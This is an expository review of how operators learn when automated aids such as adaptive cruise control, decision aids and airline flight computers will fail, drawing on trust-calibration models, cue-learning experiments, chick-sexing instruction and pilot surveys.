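# How operators learn when an automated system will fail, and whether pointing out cues can replace long experience

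## Mental models of automation and how they are measured

A mental model of automation is a person's working understanding of what an automated system does, how it does it and when it will fail. Pilots use such models to predict what their autopilots will do next, as drivers do with cruise control and doctors do with software that flags patients as high-risk.

A driver has had a new car for a week. Its adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and automatically slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows. The driver has used the system on the motorway every morning in clear weather, and it has worked every time. On the eighth morning there is fog on the road, and the driver has to decide whether to leave the system on.

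A driver who has used adaptive cruise control only on a week of clear mornings cannot tell from that experience how it will work in fog. Land Rover tells drivers in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, part of an owner's manual, not to use the system in poor visibility, "specifically fog, heavy rain, spray or snow". Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems* also puts fog first in its list of reasons to switch off, which includes heavy traffic, construction zones, off-ramps, winding roads and towing a trailer on a steep slope. A driver who reads such a warning on the first day may not remember it a week later, at speed, or recognise the haze ahead as the fog in the warning.

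The two questions are how people learn when an automated system will fail, and whether telling or showing them the critical conditions can replace long experience.

The cruise control in this scene is an *automated aid*, a system that recommends, warns or acts while a person stays responsible for the outcome. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the aid, such as a pilot, a driver or someone asking a language model a question.

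### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that people can act on what is about to happen. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts that Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that predicts the tides correctly but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Decades later, Philip Johnson-Laird developed a separate theory to explain how people understand discourse and draw conclusions from it. In his theory, a mental model does resemble what it represents, in that its structure matches that of the situation as far as possible.

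Norman watched people use calculators, cameras and text editors, and in *Some Observations on Mental Models* he reported that their understanding was "surprisingly meager". Calculator users pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whether or not the calculator needed it. Some admitted that the habit was partly superstition, but it spared them from remembering which calculators needed it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that a model need not be accurate so long as it works. The last point should worry anyone who supervises an automated aid that rarely fails, because a model that leaves out the failures altogether will still work on most days.

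A functional definition of a mental model suits automation best. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) define a mental model as whatever allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this comes close to calling all knowledge a mental model, which would make the term useless. Focusing on prediction narrows the definition, because the driver in the fog needs an understanding that leads to the right expectation about the next few hundred metres.

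### What the aid is for, how often it is right, and when it is wrong

The term "mental model" is often used for three kinds of knowledge about an aid: what it is for, how often it is right, and when it will be wrong. An operator can have the first two without the third. For example, a driver knows that cruise control keeps a gap to the car in front, and after a week has seen it work every time, but neither is enough to predict when it will fail.

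The difference between knowing how often a system fails and knowing when it will fail is easy to underrate. Suppose fog covers the road on one trip in twenty. One cruise control fails on every foggy trip and only then, while another fails on one trip in twenty with no pattern. Both work 95% of the time, so a driver who knows only that figure can't tell them apart. But a driver who knows that the first system fails in fog can avoid every failure by switching it off in fog, while a driver using the second has to stay on guard all the time.

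Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define an aid's *error boundary* as the line between the situations it handles correctly and those in which it errs. They write it as a function f(x, h(x)), where x is the input and h(x) is the aid's output. The function is true if the output is correct and false otherwise. (The decision boundary, a more familiar term in machine learning, separates the system's possible answers from one another, regardless of which are correct.) The operator's mental model is a second function, m(x′), which marks the situations in which the operator trusts the aid. It uses x′ instead of x because the operator judges by the features he or she can observe, which may differ from the ones the system uses. The later discussion of image and text classifiers covers how simple or irregular an error boundary can be.

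A *cue* is an observable feature of the situation that predicts whether the aid will be right, such as fog or a missing lane line when driving. A cue need not cause the failure, but the operator must be able to perceive it. If the aid fails because of something no one in the car can see, there is no cue to learn. *Edge cases* are situations at or beyond the limits of what designers built a system to handle. For AI systems that take text or images, researchers often describe these limits as a set of *failure patterns*, each a description in words of a group of inputs on which the system often errs.

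Rouse and Morris argue that predicting what a system will do requires both a rule about how it behaves and a correct reading of the present state, a distinction they thought researchers had neglected. Either can be wrong on its own. A driver may know to switch the system off in fog but misjudge how thick the fog is, and to an observer, the mistake looks the same as not knowing the rule.

### Trust and reliance

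Operators' knowledge of an aid affects how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Calibrated trust* matches the automation's capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them.

A driver whose trust in the cruise control stays at 95% in all weather is right about its average reliability but badly wrong about it on every foggy trip. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for trust that follows changes in an aid's capability from one moment or situation to the next. Calibrated trust, as meant here, includes temporal specificity. An operator's trust has to fit the current situation, and that requires some grasp of the error boundary.

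Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. *Overreliance* means following the aid when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Rejecting an aid when it is right is called *underreliance* or *disuse*, and Lee and See's example is a group of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Warnings about an aid's failures can move people from overreliance to disuse. For example, a driver might stop using cruise control altogether without having learned where it fails.

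### Use, briefings and context information

Norman lists observation, instruction and inference as the ways people acquire beliefs about a system. For automated aids, it helps to divide learning by when people receive the information.

Most people first learn about an automated system by using it. *Exposure* is the amount and variety of a person's direct interaction with the system. Variety deserves as much attention as amount, because someone who uses the system only on clear mornings won't see how it performs in fog, however often they use it. Even in conditions where the system can fail, failures may be so rare that a person sees none in a short period of use.

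A *briefing* is information about the aid's abilities and limits that the operator gets before use. The pages from the car manuals are briefings, as are a dealer's five-minute talk and a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes with dates. Some briefings list the conditions in which the system fails. Others explain how it works and leave the operator to infer those conditions. For example, Land Rover's system uses radar. A driver who learns this, and who knows that ships use radar to see through fog, could reasonably infer that the system works in fog, the opposite of what the company advises. Rouse and Morris, who reviewed training in process control and electronics repair, concluded that knowledge of theory and principles does not necessarily improve performance, and that much depends on guidance in how and when to use it.

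*Context information* consists of facts about the current situation that the operator sees during the task, such as a dashboard reading of visibility in metres. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates a person's mental models, which are general and fairly stable, from their awareness of the situation, which needs constant updating. A briefing is meant to shape the mental model, while a visibility reading updates awareness of the situation. The reading helps only an operator who already knows, or can work out, that visibility affects the aid. An operator who repeatedly sees low readings and failures together may learn that connection.

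Outside the laboratory, these sources mix. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, lists instructions, explanations and the user's own experience as joint influences on the mental model. A driver with six months' experience has probably also leafed through the manual, seen warning lights and heard a colleague's story. People also bring existing beliefs to a new system. Norman points to earlier experience with similar devices, and Rouse and Morris to physics students who kept their wrong intuitions about motion after a course had taught them the correct laws. A briefing may therefore have to correct an existing belief as well as provide a new one.

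### Three measures, and what each misses

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Norman called a researcher's description of one "a model of a model", and there is no standard method for producing that description. Most studies of automation use one or more of three measures.

Knowledge questionnaires are the most direct way to measure mental models. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, for example, drivers rated the statement that their car's automation could function in any type of bend. Some researchers also ask how confident people are. The quiz in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested people's understanding of a machine-learning task they had worked on with a chatbot. It gave credit for high confidence in true statements and low confidence in false ones.

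Such tests are easy to give, and their results are easy to compare. However, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) points out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. Asking can also change the mental model, since a driver who has never thought about bends will start to do so on reading an item about them. People also know things they cannot put into words, and they do not always act on what they say. Rouse and Morris cite operators of a simulated industrial process whose accounts of what they would do differed from what they did.

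In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They found that this feeling can diverge from the actual ability to predict the system, so an operator's confidence is weak evidence of that ability.

Prediction tasks directly test how well people can anticipate an automated aid's behavior, including its failures. The researcher shows them a situation and asks what the aid will do or whether it will be correct. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) recommends these tasks as an efficient way to assess a mental model, provided that people also rate their confidence and explain their answers, because a correct prediction can rest on a wrong reason. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*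 includes counterfactual predictions, about what would happen under different circumstances.

Predictions are hard to score. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a person who always answers "it will succeed" scores 95% without knowing anything about its failures. Researchers therefore need to include enough failures and score them separately. Being asked for a prediction also makes people look for cues that they might never look for while driving, and researchers have to account for this.

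Decisions to follow or override the aid are the measure closest to what we want to know in practice, but also the hardest to interpret. A radiologist who rejects the software's wrong advice may know where the software tends to fail, or may simply know the right diagnosis. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement with the aid may only reflect overlap between the person's judgement and the aid's.

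The usual remedy is to have people answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way, and 10 used measures that count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. A person who drops a wrong answer for right advice, or keeps a right answer against wrong advice, has shown some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the method suits diagnosis better than driving, where the car acts before anyone has given a first answer. It also cannot separate what people know about the aid from what they know about the task.

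Lee and See mention that workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect these decisions. A tired operator may follow an aid despite partly distrusting it, and a careful operator who checks everything will catch the errors without having predicted any of them, much like the people who pressed CLEAR three times.

Different measures of a person's mental model can lead to opposite conclusions. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died after a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot* cites federal investigators' documents showing he had told his wife that the system had veered toward the same barrier before. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot'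 feature* reports that, according to data from the car, he had corrected the steering there on earlier trips. On the last trip, the car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds, and investigators found no evidence of braking or evasive action. Huang could have correctly answered a question about that stretch of road, and could probably have predicted what the car would do there. A researcher who had only his complaints would have judged his mental model accurate, while one who had only the data from those six seconds would have concluded that he did not know of the danger.

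## What a short run of trials can teach: ship classification experiments

In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, operators used an aid for classifying ships. Researchers controlled how often the aid failed and asked the operators to estimate its reliability after every trial.

The students watched a sea chart on which ships appeared as small white circles. They used a set of rules to sort each ship into one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. A student first chose a class and rated their confidence in it. The aid then recommended a class, which the student could accept or reject. A feedback screen showed the correct class, and there the student also used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely the aid was to get the next ship right. The slider reset to 50 each time, so students could not repeat their last answer by leaving it alone.

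The aid's true reliability changed during the trials, and nobody warned the students when it did. In the first experiment, one group began with an aid that was right 90% of the time and another with an aid that was right 60% of the time. After 40 ships, both aids moved to 75%. In the second experiment, one group had a steady 75%, while two others switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%. Students in the third experiment were told at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. It stayed at 90% except for a stretch of 40 ships, when it fell to 70%, 50% or 30% depending on the group. The eight conditions included 240 students in total, after the researchers dropped 20 who seemed not to be using the slider seriously.

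On average, the students' estimates followed the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The aid's most recent answer had a large effect on their estimates.

### How an estimate changes after one error

In 2024, researchers went back to these data and fitted eight models to each student's series of estimates, to find out what kind of learning could have produced it. One of them was the *delta rule*, a standard model of learning from prediction errors:

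new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the person closes each time. Suppose someone thinks an aid is right 90% of the time, has a learning rate of 0.1 and then sees it make a mistake:

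0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81

A correct answer would have raised the estimate only to 0.91. Getting back from 0.81 to 0.90 takes about six correct answers in a row.

The delta rule in effect averages past outcomes, giving more weight to recent ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. A rival model assumed that students treat the aid's reliability as fixed and weigh all their experience equally, as a simple Bayesian calculation would. The models' predictions differ after a long run of successes. If someone starts with no opinion and sees 100 correct answers followed by one error, the Bayesian model predicts that the error will lower their estimate of the aid's reliability from 99% to 98%. Under the delta rule, the same error would lower an estimate of 99% to 89%.

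The best-fitting model was a *two-kernel* delta rule. In this model, a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but reports the fast one when the two drift too far apart, which suggests that something about the aid has changed.

Suppose both estimates start at 0.90, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.4 (chosen only for illustration), and the person switches to the fast estimate when the gap exceeds 0.2. After one error, the slow estimate is 0.855 and the fast one is 0.54. The gap is over 0.3, so the person reports 54%. If the aid gets the next ship right, the slow estimate rises to 0.86 and the fast one to 0.72. The gap is now below 0.2, so the person returns to the slow estimate and reports 86%. A single delta rule had trouble with this pattern because a learning rate high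 enough to match the students' sharp reactions to the latest answer was too high to match the slower drift in their estimates over dozens of ships.

The other candidates were three models in which people recall particular past experiences, one in which they keep their estimate until it seems wrong and then change it abruptly, and a baseline with no learning. The two-kernel rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, because of one student with unusual answers.

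These results describe the groups, but individual students varied a great deal. For 83% of the students, one of the models was clearly better than the rest. Among these students, the best model was either the single or the two-kernel delta rule for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. The model with occasional jumps was best for 9% to 37%, and the baseline without learning was best for 7% to 47%. Some students in that last group may not have been trying.

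*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people often left their estimates unchanged. It reanalysed 7,200 trials in which a different group of 240 people used AI answers to questions about grammar, travel plans and pictures. After each trial, people saw whether the AI had been right and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the report did not change. On average, people seemed to adjust by about half as much as they would have under a Bayesian calculation, but when they did change their reports, they adjusted by nearly the full amount. Biswas and colleagues caution that this second figure excludes all the unchanged reports. They also note that some people who gave an unchanged report may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number.

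After about 100 trials, many people have a fair idea of how often an aid is right, though they give too much weight to its last few answers. In the ship experiments, participants could not learn to predict which ships the aid would get wrong, because its errors were unrelated to any feature of the ships.

### How many trials it takes to see a failure

The ship aid was wrong on at least one ship in twenty, and usually on far more. Many real aids fail much less often, so a short run may contain no failure to learn from. If an aid errs on 2% of trials, independently each time, the chance of seeing no error in n trials is 0.98^n, which is 82% for 10 trials and 13% for 100. An operator needs about 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At one trial per drive, someone who commutes by car twice a day, five days a week, would need about 15 weeks.

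By the same arithmetic, an aid that fails 26% of the time would still complete ten trials without an error one time in twenty, so an operator who sees such a run can't safely conclude that the aid hardly ever fails. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate at which an error-free run would still happen one time in twenty.

| Trials in a row without an error | Chance of such a run if the aid errs 2% of the time | Highest error rate still compatible with the run |
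|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 149 | 5% | 2.0% |

Edge cases in driving can be rarer than 2%, and the rarer they are, the more trips it takes to encounter one. If a failure occurs once in a thousand trips on average, a driver needs almost 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

All this assumes that the operator notices every error. If half go unnoticed, an aid that errs 2% of the time looks like one that errs 1% of the time, and the 149 trials become 299. In *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), experimenters varied how much exposure people had to a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were, then examined the sensitivity and calibration of their reliability estimates. It makes sense to separate these two measures, because a person may correctly rate a better aid above a worse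 one and still underestimate both by a wide margin.

Rare failures are a problem for researchers too. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. To keep the system about as accurate as modern ones, the experimenters could include only two errors at each level of time pressure. Most people failed to overturn those errors. Their accuracy on these trials dropped by between 31% and 45% once they had seen the system's answer, but two errors per condition were too few to show much about whether time pressure made the drop larger. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building an aid that errs far more often, as in one simulated Mars landing where the aid erred on 40% of trials. But people then learn about failures much faster than they would with a good product.

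### Depending on the aid before knowing it well

Operators have to decide how far to depend on an aid long before they have seen 149 trials. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang followed 41 university students through 100 trials in four quarters. In each ten-second trial, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and also had to report any human figure in four photographs from a simulated drone. The student could see only one of the two displays at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and the student could accept this or check the photographs. The aid was right on 21 of its 30 danger alerts and on 59 of the 70 trials it called safe, but the students were not told these figures.

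In the first quarter of the trials, students acted on 29% of danger alerts without looking at the photographs. By the last quarter, they did so for 54%. For "safe" messages, the figure rose from 44% to 65%. These averages suggest that the group was slowly adjusting its reliance to match the aid's accuracy, which was 70% for alerts and 84% for "safe" messages.

The average fell in the middle because most students had settled on one of two opposite policies. By the last quarter, about 15 of the 41 acted on more than nine in ten alerts without checking, and about as many did so on fewer than one in ten. With "safe" messages, 20 students almost always accepted them without checking and 6 almost never did.

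The students who took the aid's word had some reason to. As a group, the students' scores for following the circle rose from 156 to 202, while their scores for spotting threats stayed at about 100. They had learned that checking lost them points on the circle task, but had not become better at catching the aid's mistakes. The split does show some learning about *when* the aid was right, since more students were willing to trust "safe", the message that was more often correct. Schuler and Yang gave the students feedback after every trial, whether or not they had checked, but an operator who stops checking in ordinary work may lose the main way of finding out about errors.

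### Why "when" is harder to learn than "how often"

The cruise control described earlier always fails in fog and only in fog, which occurs on every twentieth trip. If its driver learns by the simple delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and keeps one estimate of its reliability for all weather, each failure cuts the estimate by a tenth, and the 19 clear trips that follow raise it again. The estimate soon settles into a cycle. It is 98% as the driver enters the fog, where the system is certain to fail, and 89% on the first clear trip afterwards, where it is certain to work. The driver's trust is therefore highest just before each failure. More experience does not help, because the cycle repeats for as long as the driver keeps a single estimate.

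The driver can avoid this problem by keeping a separate estimate for fog. If that estimate also starts at 90%, six foggy trips bring it below 50%. But it takes 120 trips to get six foggy ones, and the driver must have thought to track fog.

People can do this kind of learning when conditions are good. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only cue. The AI was wrong half the time. For one group, its answer was usually correct when the score was above 50%. For two others, the threshold was 75% because the AI was overconfident, or 25% because it was underconfident. Accuracy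 in these three groups rose from between 55% and 62% in the first ten trials to between 86% and 88% in the last ten of 50.

A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. They went from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never properly learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Much like those who succeeded, the people who failed had started out believing that high confidence means a good answer. By the end they had dropped that belief, but they treated the confidence score as meaningless instead of learning that low confidence was the better sign.

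Li and Steyvers explain their results with a version of the delta rule that has room for a cue:

log-odds of the AI being right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight the person gives to the confidence score. Log-odds express probabilities on a scale where 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive, and lower ones are negative. After each trial, b changes by a learning rate times the prediction error, as before. The change in w is also multiplied by the log-odds of the confidence score. If the AI states a confidence of 50%, the log-odds are zero, so w doesn't change and the person learns nothing about the cue from that trial.

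The same holds for fog if we code it as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Under this rule, clear mornings can raise or lower a driver's general trust in the system, but they don't change the weight on fog, no matter how many there are.

Some theories of learning don't use running estimates. In the model from *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021), a person stores each experience as a record of the cues, the choice and the outcome. In a new situation, the person blends the outcomes of past experiences, giving more weight to those that are similar, recent or frequent. This seems closer to how a driver would describe the process. But it leads to the same difficulty on the first foggy morning, because the driver has only memories of clear mornings to draw on. Lebiere and colleagues list unfamiliar or missing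 cues among the things that can disrupt a person's calibration.

Rarity is one difficulty, and another is that cues occur together. Suppose a driver makes 100 trips, 25 of them on cold mornings. Five of the cold mornings are also foggy, and the cruise control fails on those five. Every failure the driver can remember happened in both cold and fog. The evidence that fog is to blame is the 20 cold, clear mornings without a failure, which are easy to forget. If every cold morning were foggy, no amount of driving would show which cue was to blame.

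Now suppose the driver blames the cold and switches the system off on all cold mornings. This avoids every failure, but the driver never sees the system work on a cold, clear day, which could correct the mistake. Because the rule works, the driver will probably keep it for years. Outcomes can stay hidden in other ways too. A cruise control that would miss a stopped car does no visible harm while the lane is empty, and a radiologist may learn only months later, or never, that the software overlooked a tumour.

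### Outcomes compared with information about the task

Psychologists have studied how people learn from uncertain cues since the 1950s, mostly without any automation. In a typical experiment, a person sees several cues, predicts a number or a category, and then sees the right answer. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 references to such work. In 1955, Smedslund ran the first experiment with several cues and found that people learned slowly and inefficiently, with large differences between them. People do somewhat better than this suggests on simple tasks. They quickly learn straight-line relationships between a cue and an outcome, but Brehmer found in 1987 that his students did not learn curved ones at all.

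Ordinary use of an aid provides, at best, *outcome feedback*, which shows people the right answer after each trial. *Task information* instead tells people how strongly each cue predicts the outcome. In 1965, Todd and Hammond compared the two by having 72 undergraduates estimate a number on the back of a card from three features of a drawing on the front. Students who could compare their use of each feature with its true value as a predictor did better than students who saw the right number after each card. Giving students both kinds of feedback brought no further gain.

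That left open which part of the feedback had helped, the facts about the task or the facts about the student's own habits. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the evidence in 1989 and concluded that it was the facts about the task. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this directly. Its 133 students predicted how many games baseball teams would win, and did so again a week later. Students who received task information in between did better than those who received no feedback. Information about how they had weighed the cues did not help, either alone or added to task information. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) used the same task with 323 students, all of whom received some kind of feedback. Task information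 was again necessary for improvement, and it made little difference whether the feedback came as numbers or as graphs.

Neither experiment included a group that learned from outcomes alone, so they cannot show that task information works better than experience. Todd and Hammond's result and Adelman (1981) address that question more directly. Adelman compared outcome feedback with *cognitive feedback*, which includes task information among other things. When the names of the cues gave people no hint of how they worked, cognitive feedback led to better results than outcome feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. Wigton and colleagues had medical students diagnose urinary tract infections in simulated patients. Students who saw how their weighting of the findings differed from the correct one became more accurate than students who learned only whether each diagnosis was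 right.

Not all information about a task helps. In 1981, Hendrix and Dudycha gave people instructions about correlations and cue validities, and those without statistical training could not use them. When the cues had meaningful labels, people did very well with no instructions or feedback. Extra feedback has often failed or done harm when the cues are categories rather than quantities. According to *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009), it can work in those tasks too if it helps people see which way each cue points. "The system fails in fog" does this, but "visibility correlates with performance at 0.4" probably does not.

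In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter has already picked out the cues and shown them to the learner, which makes the task easier than learning to use an automated aid in real life. Klayman studied the harder problem in 1988, with 36 students who had to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended partly on cues nobody had pointed out. The students discovered some of these cues from outcomes alone, and were better at it when they could design their own trials. That kind of experimenting would be unsafe in a car in fog.

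### One minute of instruction and years of practice

The most striking case of a cue replacing practice comes from poultry farming. Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, but the difference is so slight that nobody had a visual method until one emerged in Japan in the late 1920s. Professionals look at each chick for about half a second, sort around 1,000 an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim not to know how they decide.

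In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) wanted to know what professional chick sexers had learned. Biederman had looked at a published set of pictures of chick genitals on and off for almost two decades and could not tell the males from the females. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the parts of the pictures that mattered. He identified a bump the size of a pinhead, which is round in males and pointed or flat in females.

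They gave 18 of the pictures to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that told them where to find the bump and what shape to look for. When everyone sorted the pictures again, the average score rose from 60.5% to 84% among people who had read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% among those who had not. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures. The newcomers also began to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

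The photograph test understated the professionals' skill, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of work. The pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed newcomers' to 90%. Both are well below what professionals achieve with live birds, which they can press gently to make the bump change shape. Some of the photographs were misleading, and all five professionals got the same female wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their newcomers could have matched the professionals in a hatchery, where the work also demands skilled hands.

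The minute of instruction did spare the newcomers the search for the cue, because Carlson had told Biederman and Shiffrar where to look. The cue was also visible in most of the pictures. A driver who is told that cruise control fails in fog is spared the same search, but may then go weeks without any fog in which to apply the rule.

By their own accounts, the professionals reached 95% accuracy after about two and a half months and their top level after two to six years, at roughly a million birds a year. Their accounts suggest that much of the later period was spent learning extremely rare types, in which the usual difference in shape does not show. None of the professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had ever seen a picture of one of these types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of them could shorten those years, because trainees could compare them side by side instead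 of waiting for them to hatch.

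## Gaps that years of use leave: airline pilots and flight computers

Airline pilots are a good test of whether long use is enough to learn an automated aid, because they train on it, pass a simulator check and then work with it every day. In 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener, an aviation human factors researcher, asked Boeing 757 pilots about the aircraft's computers. Of those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

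Researchers call an unexpected action by the automation, or an unexpected failure to act, an *automation surprise*. A common cause is *mode confusion*, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Airline pilots have many modes to keep track of. They can type a whole flight plan into a keyboard unit, and the flight management system will follow it for hours, steering the aircraft and controlling its speed and height. They can also use knobs on a separate panel to set one target at a time, such as a new heading. Each of these options has its own modes, and the system sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilots, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed becomes unsafe.

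### What pilots reported, and what they got wrong in a simulator

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) followed up Wiener's survey with two studies of Boeing 737-300 pilots. The first, published in a journal in 1992, was a questionnaire that asked for detailed accounts of surprises. It went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. They averaged 7,714 flying hours, but only 944 on this aircraft. US rules limit airline pilots to 1,000 hours a year, so that probably means a year or two on the type.

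Forty-five percent of these pilots agreed that the system had modes and features they did not understand. Most people who received the questionnaire did not answer it, and pilots who had been surprised by the computers may have been more likely to reply. The pilots' descriptions are therefore more useful evidence than the percentages.

The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer works out a climb or descent and flies it. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000, and they did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were past that point. The computer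 then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to its upper limit. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

In the second study, published in 1994, 20 pilots flew an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for an average of 1,011 hours, and six were about to finish their training. An instructor played the copilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods had built the flight around the problems from the survey, so every pilot faced situations that might not come up in months of ordinary flying.

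Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any one routine task, such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks. One of these was abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they move forward again. When asked how they would stop the aircraft, 16 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. They may be right, since they were only describing what they would do, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them.

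Pilots had similar trouble with the automatic approach mode. Once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams, pilots can switch it off in three ways. Three pilots knew all of them and seven knew none. A pilot might need one immediately if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

Experience in ordinary airline service did make a clear difference on a few tasks:

| Problem in the simulator | Experienced pilots (of 14) | Pilots finishing training (of 6) |
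|---|---|---|
| Could not explain how to program a descent to avoid traffic | 0 | 5 |
| Forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its targets | 2 | 5 |
| Did not know what the system does if the chosen climb is too steep | 5 | 6 |
| Had difficulty using the navigation computer to join a course leading away from a radio beacon | 7 | 6 |

The experienced pilots were also better at choosing the right mode for the situation. To join that course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 preferred a quicker method that let them keep their eyes off the keyboard, while five of the six newcomers chose the computer. But the two groups did not differ much on the aborted take-off and most of the other unusual tasks. With only six newcomers, the study could have missed moderate differences, but the pattern makes sense if pilots learn from flying mainly what they regularly have to do in flight.

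### How a gap survives

Suppose air traffic control asks a pilot to slow down during cruise. The pilot enters the lower speed on the computer's cruise page, but the system does not copy it to the descent page, which still holds the old, higher speed. When the descent begins an hour later, the aircraft speeds up when the pilot expects it to slow down. The pilot turns the speed knob on the panel, the aircraft slows, and the flight ends normally. Several pilots in the survey reported this surprise. A pilot can correct the speed this way without learning why the aircraft sped up.

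The delay makes the aircraft's behaviour harder to explain, because the pilot has to remember an entry made an hour earlier. The speed that explains the behaviour is on a display page that nobody has open. Wiener summed up the questions he heard most often in such cockpits as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Pilots who cannot tell why the automation did something unexpected learn little from it about what the automation will do next.

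Some conditions are also rare, and the earlier arithmetic of rare failures applies to them. But unlike the students in the ship experiments, pilots can avoid the modes they do not understand. The 737-300 has at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots tend to learn a few methods well and keep to them, and when the keyboard unit gets too complicated, they go back to the panel. This is sensible on a busy approach, but a mode that confuses a pilot at 100 hours may be just as confusing at 1,000, because the pilot has hardly used it since.

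The partial model usually works, so pilots have no reason to look for its gaps. One pilot told Sarter and Woods after the simulator flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." In the survey, 28% of pilots with under 1,200 hours on the 737-300 said there were no modes they did not understand, compared with 67% of pilots with more hours. Some of that difference must be real learning. But the simulator flights revealed more and worse problems than the survey answers had suggested, especially among experienced pilots, so some of it may be because pilots' confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

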